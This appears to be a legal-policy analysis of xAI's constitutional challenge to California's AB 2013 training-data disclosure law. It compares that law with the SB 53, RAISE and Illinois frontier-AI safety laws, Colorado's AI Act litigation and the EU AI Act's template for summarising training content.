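This should worry California's lawyers in the AB 2013 case. Wright's order also supports the argument that Bernal put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Quoting the Ninth Circuit's 2022 decision on acrylamide warnings, Wright wrote that a challenger must first make a "colorable claim" that a law infringes its free speech, and that the burden then shifts to the government. A company forced to publish a document can easily meet that first requirement.

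California can reply that it needs less evidence for a more modest goal. Its 7 to 8 percent figure supported the claim that reporting leads companies to cut emissions. The main claim for AB 2013 is that summaries inform buyers, and in *Stolfi* common sense was enough to establish that.

AB 2013 is also much cheaper to comply with. The chairman of U-Haul's parent company estimated that the two climate laws would cost the company at least $3 million a year, according to the Central District of California, while OpenAI's training-data summary is about 260 words long. But *Sanchez* doesn't help California answer xAI's main complaint, the loss of its trade secrets, because the business groups in the climate case made no takings claim and a company's total emissions are rarely a valuable secret.

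### The drug makers' petition

The petition to review *Stolfi* is called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, No. 25-1018, because Sean O'Day now heads the Oregon agency that collects the price reports. PhRMA asks whether a law that compels disclosures about specific products regulates only commercial speech and so avoids strict scrutiny. It also asks whether companies in a highly regulated industry can still expect the Fifth Amendment to protect their trade secrets when a state demands them.

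Oregon waived its right to respond to the petition on 16 March 2026, as states often do when they expect a petition to fail. xAI filed its supporting brief on 26 March, and four days later the Court told Oregon to respond, according to the Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026). The request may have had nothing to do with xAI's brief, but it means that at least one justice wanted to hear more, since the Court doesn't normally take a case without a response. Oregon asked for time until 12 June and got until 29 May.

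In June the Court asked the Solicitor General for the federal government's view. The Solicitor General has no fixed deadline but often responds by December to requests made in spring or early summer, so the brief should arrive about now, if the government hasn't already filed it. The justices take about one petition in a hundred, but they take a much larger share of those on which they ask for the government's view, and they usually follow its advice.

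The government has reasons to support either side. Federal agencies themselves compel a great deal of speech, from drug labels to company accounts, so a rule that subjected most product disclosures to strict scrutiny would endanger federal laws too. Agencies also collect trade secrets from drug and pesticide makers, and a broader takings rule could expose the Treasury to claims. But the government could defend its own disclosure rules and still tell the justices that *Stolfi* goes too far.

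### Whether the Court should take the case

PhRMA can make a good case for review of its free speech claim because *Stolfi* is hard to reconcile with *X Corp.*, as Judge Bea pointed out in his dissent. Many states want to require similar reports. The full Ninth Circuit refused in October 2025 to rehear the case, so lawmakers and companies can't expect that court to resolve the conflict soon.

*Sanchez* weakens one argument for review. xAI had warned in its supporting brief that the Ninth Circuit's approach had no limiting principle. The judges in the climate case then refused to treat reports about third parties or value-laden predictions as commercial speech. Oregon can now tell the justices that the lower courts are working out the limits themselves. PhRMA can answer that neither of these limits helps a company forced to disclose plain facts about its own product.

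This case is a poor one for reviewing the takings question, because PhRMA brought a facial challenge without an example of a published secret. The justices might prefer a case where a state has exposed a company's secret or is clearly about to. They can also limit their review to the free-speech question.

The justices may soon have another option, because the losing side on any part of *Sanchez* can also petition the Supreme Court. That case would let them consider several kinds of compelled disclosure at once, but the ruling is only preliminary, and the Court often waits for a final one.

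### What a grant or a refusal would mean for xAI

If the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, *Stolfi* would still bind the judges in xAI's appeal until the justices overruled it, but those judges might wait for the outcome before ruling. If the justices took the case by about mid-January 2027, they could decide it by that summer. A later grant would probably push the decision into 2028. AB 2013 would remain in force in the meantime unless the Ninth Circuit blocked it.

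If PhRMA won on free speech and the Court limited commercial speech to proposals for a transaction, AB 2013 would face strict scrutiny and California would probably lose most of the law. A narrower win might exclude only a company's reasons for its prices from commercial speech, which would threaten the two AB 2013 topics about reasons but not the factual ones. If Oregon won on free speech, xAI would lose its main argument nationwide, including at the Supreme Court.

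A grant would help the takings claim less. California has argued that xAI should have expected more regulation, and a ruling for PhRMA on the second question could remove that argument. The justices could go further and hold that publishing a trade secret is always a taking, whatever its owner expected. Then it would not matter whether xAI had trained a given Grok model before or after Newsom signed the law. xAI would still have to identify a secret and prove that a high-level summary would reveal it, which it failed to do in March.

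A win for Oregon on takings would do limited damage to xAI's case. xAI could argue that a rule for highly regulated industries doesn't cover generative AI. The Court might also reject PhRMA's claim only because it was a facial challenge, which would not affect xAI's as-applied claim.

If the justices refuse the case, *Stolfi* stays binding in the western states but not elsewhere. xAI could raise the same questions in its own petition after losing at the Ninth Circuit. Its takings claim would have one advantage over PhRMA's, because AB 2013 has no procedure for protecting trade secrets. But the case would reach the Court at the preliminary stage, without a specific secret for the justices to rule on. xAI would have a better chance if it first returned to Judge Bernal and proved that it has a specific trade secret.

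## What the ruling signals for other American AI transparency laws

Bernal's March order binds no other court. A Ninth Circuit decision in the appeal would govern challenges to California's other AI laws, but not challenges to New York's or Illinois's.

Lawyers will cite the case widely because judges have rarely applied compelled-speech law to AI developers. They are most likely to use it against California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws concern catastrophic risk rather than training data, and some of their duties are harder to defend than anything in AB 2013.

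### What the three safety laws require

All three laws apply to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They impose the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

The laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

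SB 53 requires developers to publish two main documents, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The first is a safety framework, which every large developer must post on its website. It covers ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

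The other publication is a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework.

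Some information goes only to the state. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers also send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law.

New York legislators rewrote their law in 2026 to follow California's SB 53 closely. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a framework covering the same ten subjects and the same transparency report. But developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of their approach. The New York law also requires incident reports within 72 hours and a filing that identifies the company's owners. Large developers face a penalty of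 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act requires risk summaries to be machine-readable and delays the framework duty until 2028. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year and post a high-level summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report.

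Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. That similarity helps developers, but it also helps anyone planning to challenge the laws in court, because an argument that defeated a provision of SB 53 could also be used against nearly identical provisions in the other two.

### How each duty compares with AB 2013

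Recent rulings have depended on four features of a disclosure requirement: whether it calls for facts or judgments, whether it concerns a product that customers choose, whether the information goes to the public or to an agency, and whether the developer must adopt the state's framing of a contested issue.

| Duty | Fact or judgment | Tied to a product customers choose | Audience | State's framing |
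|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary (AB 2013) | Mostly fact | Yes | Public | Chooses the topics |
| Basic transparency report (all three laws) | Fact | Yes | Public | Almost none |
| Safety framework (all three) | The developer's plans, with some judgment | Loosely, because it covers the whole company | Public | Chooses the subjects and defines the risk |
| Risk-assessment summaries (all three) | Mostly judgment | Yes, but the risk falls largely on other people | Public | Defines the risk |
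| Audit summary and report (Illinois) | An outsider's judgment | Loosely | Public and the state | Sets the standard for the audit |
| Incident reports (all three) | Mostly fact | Loosely | State | Defines an incident |
| Summaries of internal-use risk (all three) | Mostly judgment | No | State | Defines the risk |
| Ownership statement (New York and Illinois) | Fact | No | State | None |

The basic transparency report is the public disclosure duty safest from legal challenge. It covers facts such as a model's release date and supported languages, and courts have long let states require this kind of product information. The requirement to state a model's "intended uses" is also easier to defend than AB 2013's requirement to describe how datasets further a system's purpose, because the developer doesn't have to link those uses to any dataset.

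AB 2013 lets developers write their own training-data summaries, whereas Illinois will make a company post an outside auditor's criticism of it. A company could object that this is even more intrusive than having to give its own opinion. Illinois also has an obvious narrower option, because the developer must send the redacted audit report to a state agency and the Attorney General, and either could post it. Still, the auditor's main task is to check whether the company followed the law, which is much less political than defining hate speech.

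Where a company sues will matter too. New York is in the Second Circuit, which applied the lenient Zauderer test beyond deceptive advertising as early as *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), a case about labels for lamps containing mercury. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, which in *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006) rejected an Illinois rule requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, partly because deciding which games qualified was a matter of opinion. Precedent is therefore more favorable to New York than to Illinois, whose law also calls for the most judgment.

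### Why a risk assessment is harder to defend

Suppose a hospital is choosing a model to summarise patients' notes. A training-data summary that mentioned medical journals would help it judge whether the model suits the job. A published assessment of whether the model could help a terrorist grow a virus would be of very little use in making that judgment, and matters mainly to people who may never use the model.

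Bernal treated training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose a product. That reasoning fits the virus assessment badly. California could answer that some customers care about a developer's safety record, and that a model that evades its user's control is a defective product. This argument is good for some of the risks but weak for biological weapons.

The assessments also contain predictions, because a developer has to consider whether its model "will materially contribute" to a future disaster. In its November climate ruling, the Ninth Circuit blocked reports on companies' future climate risks partly because they involved predictions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court objected to making companies give opinions on what might harm children.

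California has a better reply here than it had in either of those cases. SB 53 requires developers to summarise assessments that they carried out under frameworks they wrote themselves, without telling them what to conclude. "We tested the model in May and concluded that it was below our threshold" is a statement of historical fact, even though it reports a judgment. Koh used similar reasoning in *Stolfi* when she allowed Oregon to ask drug makers which factors had led them to raise a price. People also disagree much less about whether mass death is bad than about what counts as misinformation, although they disagree about how likely AI is to cause mass death.

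SB 53 is more likely than AB 2013 to face strict scrutiny, but it also has a better chance of surviving it. Preventing an attack that kills more than 50 people is plainly a compelling interest, whereas California would struggle to show a compelling interest in telling shoppers about datasets. AB 2013 therefore depends heavily on being classified as a regulation of commercial speech.

The state would have difficulty showing narrow tailoring. A challenger would point out that California already receives some risk assessments in confidence and ask why the rest couldn't go to the same office. It might add that the leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required it. The legislature anticipated the second point in SB 53's findings, where it conceded that publication was already common practice but said that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. In court,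 the state would need examples of what the voluntary reports left out.

xAI's trade-secret argument would be much weaker against these laws. All three let developers redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. If xAI won its appeal only because AB 2013 lacks such a clause, the safety laws would lose nothing.

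### Other bills on training data

Washington State's House Bill 1168 and New York's proposed Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, both introduced in 2025, would follow AB 2013 in requiring developers to post information about the data used to train generative AI. Bills like these would raise nearly the same free-speech questions, but their sponsors can still avoid two of AB 2013's weaknesses by letting developers redact trade secrets and by exempting models released before the law passes.

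California's Assembly Bill 412, which the Assembly passed in 2025, would require developers to tell copyright owners, on request, whether their works are in a training set. The disclosure is factual, and the person receiving it has a legal stake in it. But a copyright owner isn't necessarily a customer, so the commercial-speech argument that worked for AB 2013 would be weaker. The state would probably do better to rely on its interest in helping people enforce their property rights.

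A bipartisan group in the U.S. House of Representatives has introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that it would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, to set disclosure rules for "high-impact" foundation models. Developers would have to explain where their training data comes from, how they train their models and whether they collect data from users.

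Letting an agency set the details would fix one of AB 2013's main faults. The FTC could say whether "publicly available internet data" is a sufficient description of a source, which nobody in California has done. Clear rules would leave much less room for a vagueness claim and make the free-speech and property claims easier to judge. Those two claims wouldn't necessarily be easier for the government to defeat, because the rules might require the detail that xAI calls a trade secret, and the First and Fifth Amendments bind Congress just as they bind California.

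### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

xAI has also sued over a law that goes well beyond disclosure. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The law's definition left out efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

On 9 April 2026 xAI brought six constitutional claims against Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. In the complaint, xAI (2026) accused the state of trying to embed its "preferred views" in AI systems. The company made a similar accusation about AB 2013, but the accusation has more support in the text of Colorado's law, which distinguished between kinds of discrimination.

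The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* described this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered Colorado not to start any investigation or enforcement action over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

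That order came after both sides and the federal government asked for a pause because legislators were about to change the law, so it wasn't a victory on the merits. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Chung's order covers replacement laws from the same legislative session, so it also applies to SB 26-189.

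The new law relies much more on disclosure. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that legislators dropped the annual impact assessments and the duty to report problems to the state. Developers must now give technical documentation to the businesses that deploy their systems, and consumers get a notice when they encounter such a system and an explanation after an adverse decision. These duties compare well with AB 2013's because a seller's documentation for its business customers is about as close to a transaction as a disclosure can be, and a notice that a company is using AI is a plain fact.

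Colorado's new AI law, SB 26-189, may end much of xAI's case against the law it replaces. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, notes that the new law removes many of the provisions xAI had challenged. But the law firm McDermott, in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the replacement too.

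xAI doesn't have to decide yet. Its deadline for seeking an injunction is 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. In late October business groups were still pressing Weiser to revise his proposals, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. By mid-November the docket showed neither a motion from xAI nor a ruling.

California defended its law against xAI and kept it in force, while Colorado agreed to a pause and then rewrote its law. xAI therefore got relief in Colorado without having to persuade a judge. However, Colorado legislators were already negotiating changes before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't fully explain the rewrite.

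### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law after President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

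The order required the Commerce Department's review to include laws that may force AI companies to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

The first of these instructions is rather circular, because it applies only to unconstitutional disclosure laws, and xAI and California are arguing about whether AB 2013 is unconstitutional. A president also can't repeal a state law by executive order. That takes Congress, a court, or an agency using power that Congress has given it. If the Ninth Circuit sides with California, federal lawyers will find it harder to argue that the instruction covers AB 2013, at least in the western states.

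The administration has so far focused on model outputs rather than on what companies disclose. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, its complaint in Colorado alleges a violation of equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the state. That argument would not work against a law about dataset sizes or safety tests.

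It also made it easy for the Justice Department to join the case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal-protection lawsuit that the Attorney General certifies as important to the public. xAI's case against California has no equal-protection claim, so the department couldn't use that right there. It could still ask the court for permission to join, file an amicus brief or bring its own lawsuit against California.

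In July the administration made another proposal against state AI laws on ideological grounds. Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that the proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

Congress could affect state disclosure laws more than either the task force or xAI could. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a uniform national standard. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists mandatory model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports among the bill's provisions. If the bill replaced the state laws, companies would still have to disclose information, and they could challenge the federal requirements with the same free-speech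 arguments.

### How much other laws stand to lose

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, gave the strongest warning in July. It said that if the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and found that AB 2013 failed that test, "nearly any disclosure law" could be at risk, including laws unrelated to AI. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the lawsuit to an existential risk because a loss for California is unlikely but would do enormous damage. He thought such a loss could rule out a method of regulation that interests both Congress and the states.

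He is probably right about AI safety laws in the West. If facts about a model's training data are too far removed from a sale to count as commercial speech, a plan for preventing cyberattacks is even further removed. SB 53's framework and risk-summary requirements would then face strict scrutiny almost automatically.

A ruling for xAI would threaten fewer laws than "nearly any disclosure law" suggests. A three-judge panel can't overrule *Stolfi* or *CTIA*, and the November climate ruling now protects requirements that companies report their own emissions. To rule for xAI, a panel would have to explain why training data is different from drug prices and emissions, and that explanation would limit the ruling's effect on other disclosure laws.

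Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology raised a less dramatic worry that seems more realistic. He told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" while models rapidly become more capable. Colorado already fits that description. xAI has also sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused an injunction, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue, and xAI has appealed. Such challenges can keep a state defending its law for years even if it wins every ruling.

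Sokhansanj and Arnold are calmer, writing that AI transparency laws are "not doomed" but that legislators can no longer assume judges will be lenient toward a required disclosure merely because it is factual. They don't really contradict Rashkovich and MacKenzie, who also expect California to win. But Rashkovich and MacKenzie are trying to win this case, while Sokhansanj and Arnold want legislators to write laws that depend less on its outcome. Sokhansanj and Arnold also warn that a badly drafted law, if struck down, can set a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend.

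### The drafting advice applied to SB 53

Sokhansanj and Arnold give legislators three pieces of advice:

- require facts rather than judgments;
- connect the disclosure to an AI product or how the company develops it, especially where that helps customers evaluate a model;
- don't make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

SB 53's clause on risk assessments is a good test of how the ruling applies to other laws. It requires a large developer to publish summaries of its "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" and their results. The required disclosure is closely connected to a product, because each report covers a particular model and appears by the time the developer releases it.

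It does less well on the other two points. "Catastrophic risk" is the legislature's term, and a developer that considers loss of control far-fetched must still describe how it assessed that risk. The developer can say in its summary that it thinks the risk is tiny, so the law doesn't force it to endorse the state's concern. But the clause doesn't make clear whether test results are enough for a summary or whether it must also include an overall opinion on the danger.

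A safer version would require the developer to list each test it ran for dangerous capabilities, with the date, the tester, the score and any threshold it had set beforehand. For example, a developer might report that its model answered 61 percent of a set of virology questions correctly, and that its framework calls for extra safeguards at 70 percent. Both numbers are facts that a court could check, whereas "The model poses no material risk of catastrophe" is an opinion that a company could plausibly object to having to publish.

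The safer version would also be less useful, because few readers could tell whether 61 percent on those questions is alarming or whether the developer had chosen an easy test. The people who know the model best would no longer have to tell the public how they interpret the results.

Legislators could recover some of that by having developers send their overall judgment to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, as SB 53 already does for internal use of their models. Koh's remarks in *Stolfi* about reports to the government favour that approach, but *NetChoice v. Bonta* shows that confidentiality doesn't guarantee a requirement will survive a legal challenge. It would therefore be safer to put the requirements for test results and confidential opinions in separate clauses, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other in force.

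## What the ruling means for training-data rules in Europe and elsewhere

Bernal's order has no legal force outside the United States, and neither would a Ninth Circuit decision on the First Amendment. European courts have no reason to ask whether a training-data summary is commercial speech. But large developers usually sell in both markets, and a trade secret published in one country is no longer secret anywhere.

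The ruling matters in Europe because the European Union already requires its own summary of training data, which must be more detailed than California's on some points. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces both requirements partly to academics who campaigned for "nutrition facts" for AI.

### The European duty

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", even if the model is free and open-source. That phrase is about as vague as California's "high-level summary", but the EU also told an agency to supply a form for the summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains that form and 34 paragraphs of guidance.

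Most of the form is easy to fill in. For text, images, audio and video, the provider ticks one of three size bands and describes the content. The top band for text covers anything over 10 trillion tokens. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard found that GPT-5.5 was in the same band as a small open model with three billion parameters, so the bands are little use for comparing large developers.

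Two requirements go well beyond AB 2013:

- The provider must name each "large" public dataset it used and link to it. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public-dataset material of one type, such as text or images.
- The provider must list the internet domains its crawlers took the most content from, covering the top 10 percent of all domains scraped. Small companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

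The list of domains could be enormous. A developer that had scraped five million domains would have to name 500,000 of them.

According to the Act's preamble, the Commission should take account of trade secrets, so the form requires more detail about some sources than others. A provider that has licensed data from copyright owners has to state only that it has done so and for which types of media. It has to name other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known. It never has to reveal the proportions in which it mixed its sources. The name of an exclusive supplier, probably xAI's best candidate for a trade secret in California, can therefore stay private in Europe.

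### Dates and enforcement

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they may omit information if they explain why it is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. California's legislators considered a similar allowance for older systems in June 2024 and dropped it.

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty, by comparison, is $2,500 per violation. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

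The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the powers over model providers took effect on schedule and that any person or company can now file a complaint with the AI Office. An illustrator who thinks a training-data summary is inadequate can therefore complain to the AI Office, whereas a private plaintiff in California has to show a loss of money.

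Large developers were slow to comply while regulators could not yet penalise them. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. By late July, with enforcement days away, Maynard had collected 11 entries, including ones from Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and located six more summaries.

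The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers in Europe, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have their documentation ready. He described its approach before August as very cooperative.

### AB 2013 and the European form, topic by topic

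| Topic | AB 2013 | European form |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Summary of sources or owners | Names of large public datasets and top domains, but not of licensors |
| Purpose of the datasets | How they further the system's purpose | Only the purpose of any crawler |
| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | One of three bands for each type of media |
| Types of data | Labels or general characteristics | Types of content and languages |
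| Copyright, trademarks, patents | Whether the data include protected material | Covered in some dataset descriptions, plus how the provider respects opt-outs |
| Purchase or licence | Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Whether copyright owners licensed data, and for which media |
| Personal information | Whether the data include it | Covered in some dataset descriptions, plus questions about user data |
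| Aggregate consumer information | Whether the data include it | No question |
| Cleaning | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | Measures to remove illegal content |
| Collection period | Period, and whether collection continues | Latest date, and the crawling period |
| First use | Dates | No question |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Whether the provider used it, and which models made it |
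| Crawlers | No question | Name and behaviour, such as whether they respect paywalls |

The European form requires more detail about data sources than AB 2013 but leaves out most of what is constitutionally risky in California. It has no question about how datasets further a model's purpose and no general question about why a developer cleaned its data. Those are the two AB 2013 topics closest to the opinions and reasons that the Ninth Circuit protected in *X Corp.* xAI could cite the form as proof that a government can run a disclosure scheme without those questions, while California could cite it to show how little AB 2013 requires by comparison, since the California law doesn't require developers to list half a million domain names.

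The summaries required by the two laws are also meant for different readers. California defends its summaries as help for customers, which supports treating them as commercial speech. The European Commission puts copyright owners first and adds people whose personal data a model may contain, businesses building on the model, and researchers. Most of these people are not choosing a chatbot. Strict scrutiny would have been more likely if California had justified AB 2013 mainly in European terms, so American legislators who copy the European law's form have a reason not to copy its stated aims.

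### xAI's European summaries

xAI completed the European form while it was fighting the Californian law. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated 8 July, a week before California filed its brief in the appeal. The company published another for a voice model on 29 July. On 12 August it updated the first one to cover Grok 4.6, in SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which carries the company's new name.

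These documents reveal more than the summary xAI posted for California in December 2025. The California summary didn't state the types of data, whereas both versions of the Grok 4.5 summary report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Both versions also give the dates of xAI's web crawling, January 2024 to June 2026. The August version adds that xAI fine-tuned Grok 4.6 partly on anonymised records of how people work in Cursor, a coding tool. It also states that xAI made synthetic data with its own models, including Grok 4.3, and uses a US government list of piracy sites to help decide which websites to exclude.

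Both versions still appear incomplete. xAI says it used public datasets for text, images, audio and video, but names none of them. Leaving out the names could be correct only if no dataset exceeded the 3 percent threshold, which would require at least 34 datasets for each type of media. In the space for the top domains, xAI describes kinds of website, such as patent databases and government resources. In the August version, it mentions X as an example but doesn't list the domains.

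Maynard found no public reaction from the Commission to the July summary. He also noted that this silence is neither approval nor criticism.

xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can sign to help show compliance. He is less careful on this point, writing that xAI has not signed the code. xAI did answer "No" on its form, but to a narrower question about a code with commitments to respect copyright owners' opt-outs, and that answer is consistent with its having signed only the safety chapter. The training-data summary is compulsory whether or not a provider signs the code.

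### Secret in California, public in Europe

xAI told Bernal that details of its datasets are "highly valuable — and kept secret", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. It can no longer say that about anything in its European summaries. If California demanded the types of data behind Grok 4.5 or the period of its web crawling, xAI would only have to repeat what it has already published.

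The damage to xAI's property claim is limited so far because the company withheld the most sensitive items. That could change if the AI Office insists on the list of domains. Once the list was public, xAI could hardly claim in California that its main web sources were secret, even though a foreign regulator had forced it to publish them. It could still claim secrecy for its licensed suppliers, its less-used websites and the way it combines its sources. It could also keep the sources for models released before August 2025, including Grok-1, undisclosed for longer, because their European summaries aren't due until August 2027.

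The list might also show that there was little to hide. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers have avoided publishing summaries partly because they all train on essentially the same public data and don't want to admit it. This is speculation about motive, but it fits xAI's concession that AI companies' datasets overlap. If rivals' lists were nearly identical, xAI would struggle to show that its web sources give it an advantage. If they differed a lot, xAI would have some of the evidence that Bernal found missing in March, but that part of its secret would already be public.

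European law is also relevant to what xAI could have expected when it invested. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the month xAI released Grok-2. From then on, the company knew that selling a general-purpose model in Europe would mean publishing a training-data summary. An American judge might give this little weight, because the takings test concerns expectations about American law. But for later models, xAI would still find it harder to claim that California's law surprised it. Hattingh makes the related point that governments still have time to shape what AI developers expect to keep secret.

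A developer can't simply reuse its Californian summary for the European form. OpenAI's 260-word Californian summary identifies no crawler, dataset or domain, so it would leave much of the European form blank. A completed European form would come close to meeting California's requirements if the developer added the topics it omits, such as the dates the datasets were first used.

California's supporters have made little use of this. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed a brief two weeks after xAI's first European summary, but the brief cites no European law. The European form would have been stronger evidence that disclosure is not very burdensome than the December summary, because it is longer and xAI completed it during the appeal. It is unclear whether California itself has raised the point. Because the form postdates the March order, it would be more useful if the case returns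 to Bernal.

xAI would have a fair answer. The European form lets it keep its licensors' names private, and AB 2013 doesn't expressly let it do the same. California could remove most of the force of that answer by confirming that "sources or owners" can mean categories.

### How a challenge would work in Europe

EU laws must respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression, the freedom to conduct a business, and property. A law may limit these rights if the limit is proportionate, meaning it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Whether a summary counts as commercial speech would matter much less, because a European court would use this single test to weigh the company's interests against everyone else's.

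The freedom to conduct a business offers companies fairly weak protection. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster had bought exclusive rights to football matches in Austria. EU law required it to let other channels show short news extracts and to charge them no more than the technical cost of providing access. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the rule because the public's interest in information outweighed the burden on the broadcaster. It also rejected the broadcaster's property claim, partly because the company had bought its rights after the EU adopted the rule. A developer that trained a model after August 2024 would face the same objection.

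Trade secret law wouldn't help much either. The EU's 2016 directive defines trade secrets much as American law does, but it expressly allows laws that require companies to disclose information in the public interest.

A 2005 case about animal feed, *ABNA*, would help xAI more. An EU directive required manufacturers to print the percentage of each ingredient on the label, with a 15 percent tolerance, and to give the exact percentages to any customer who asked. The Court of Justice upheld the labelling requirement but struck down the duty to give exact figures, because it exposed recipes to competitors and went further than protecting health required. xAI and California are arguing over a similar distinction between a label and a recipe.

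The Commission seems to have designed its form with such rulings in mind. Under its notice, providers need not disclose the exact mix of their data, and the footnote to that passage is an unfinished reminder to cite supporting case law from the Court. Providers also report size only in broad bands and need not name licensors, so the form requires far less detail than the duty struck down in *ABNA*.

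The list of domains is the part most vulnerable to challenge, though a challenge would probably fail. A developer could argue that the list shows rivals which websites to scrape, and that copyright owners could learn what they need by asking about their own sites. The Commission already recommends that providers voluntarily answer such requests about unlisted domains. The Commission's best reply is that owners can't rely on voluntary answers to enforce their rights, and that the list reveals neither how much a developer took from each site nor how it used the material. Many of the form's critics want it to require more. Maynard reports that 38 organisations of creators and copyright owners consider the EU's rules too weak for them to exercise their rights.

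xAI also couldn't sue in advance, as it did in California. The deadline for companies to challenge the Act directly passed in 2024. In practice, xAI would have to wait for the Commission to order a correction or impose a fine, then contest that decision in the EU's courts and argue that the form itself is unlawful.

### The effect outside the United States and the EU

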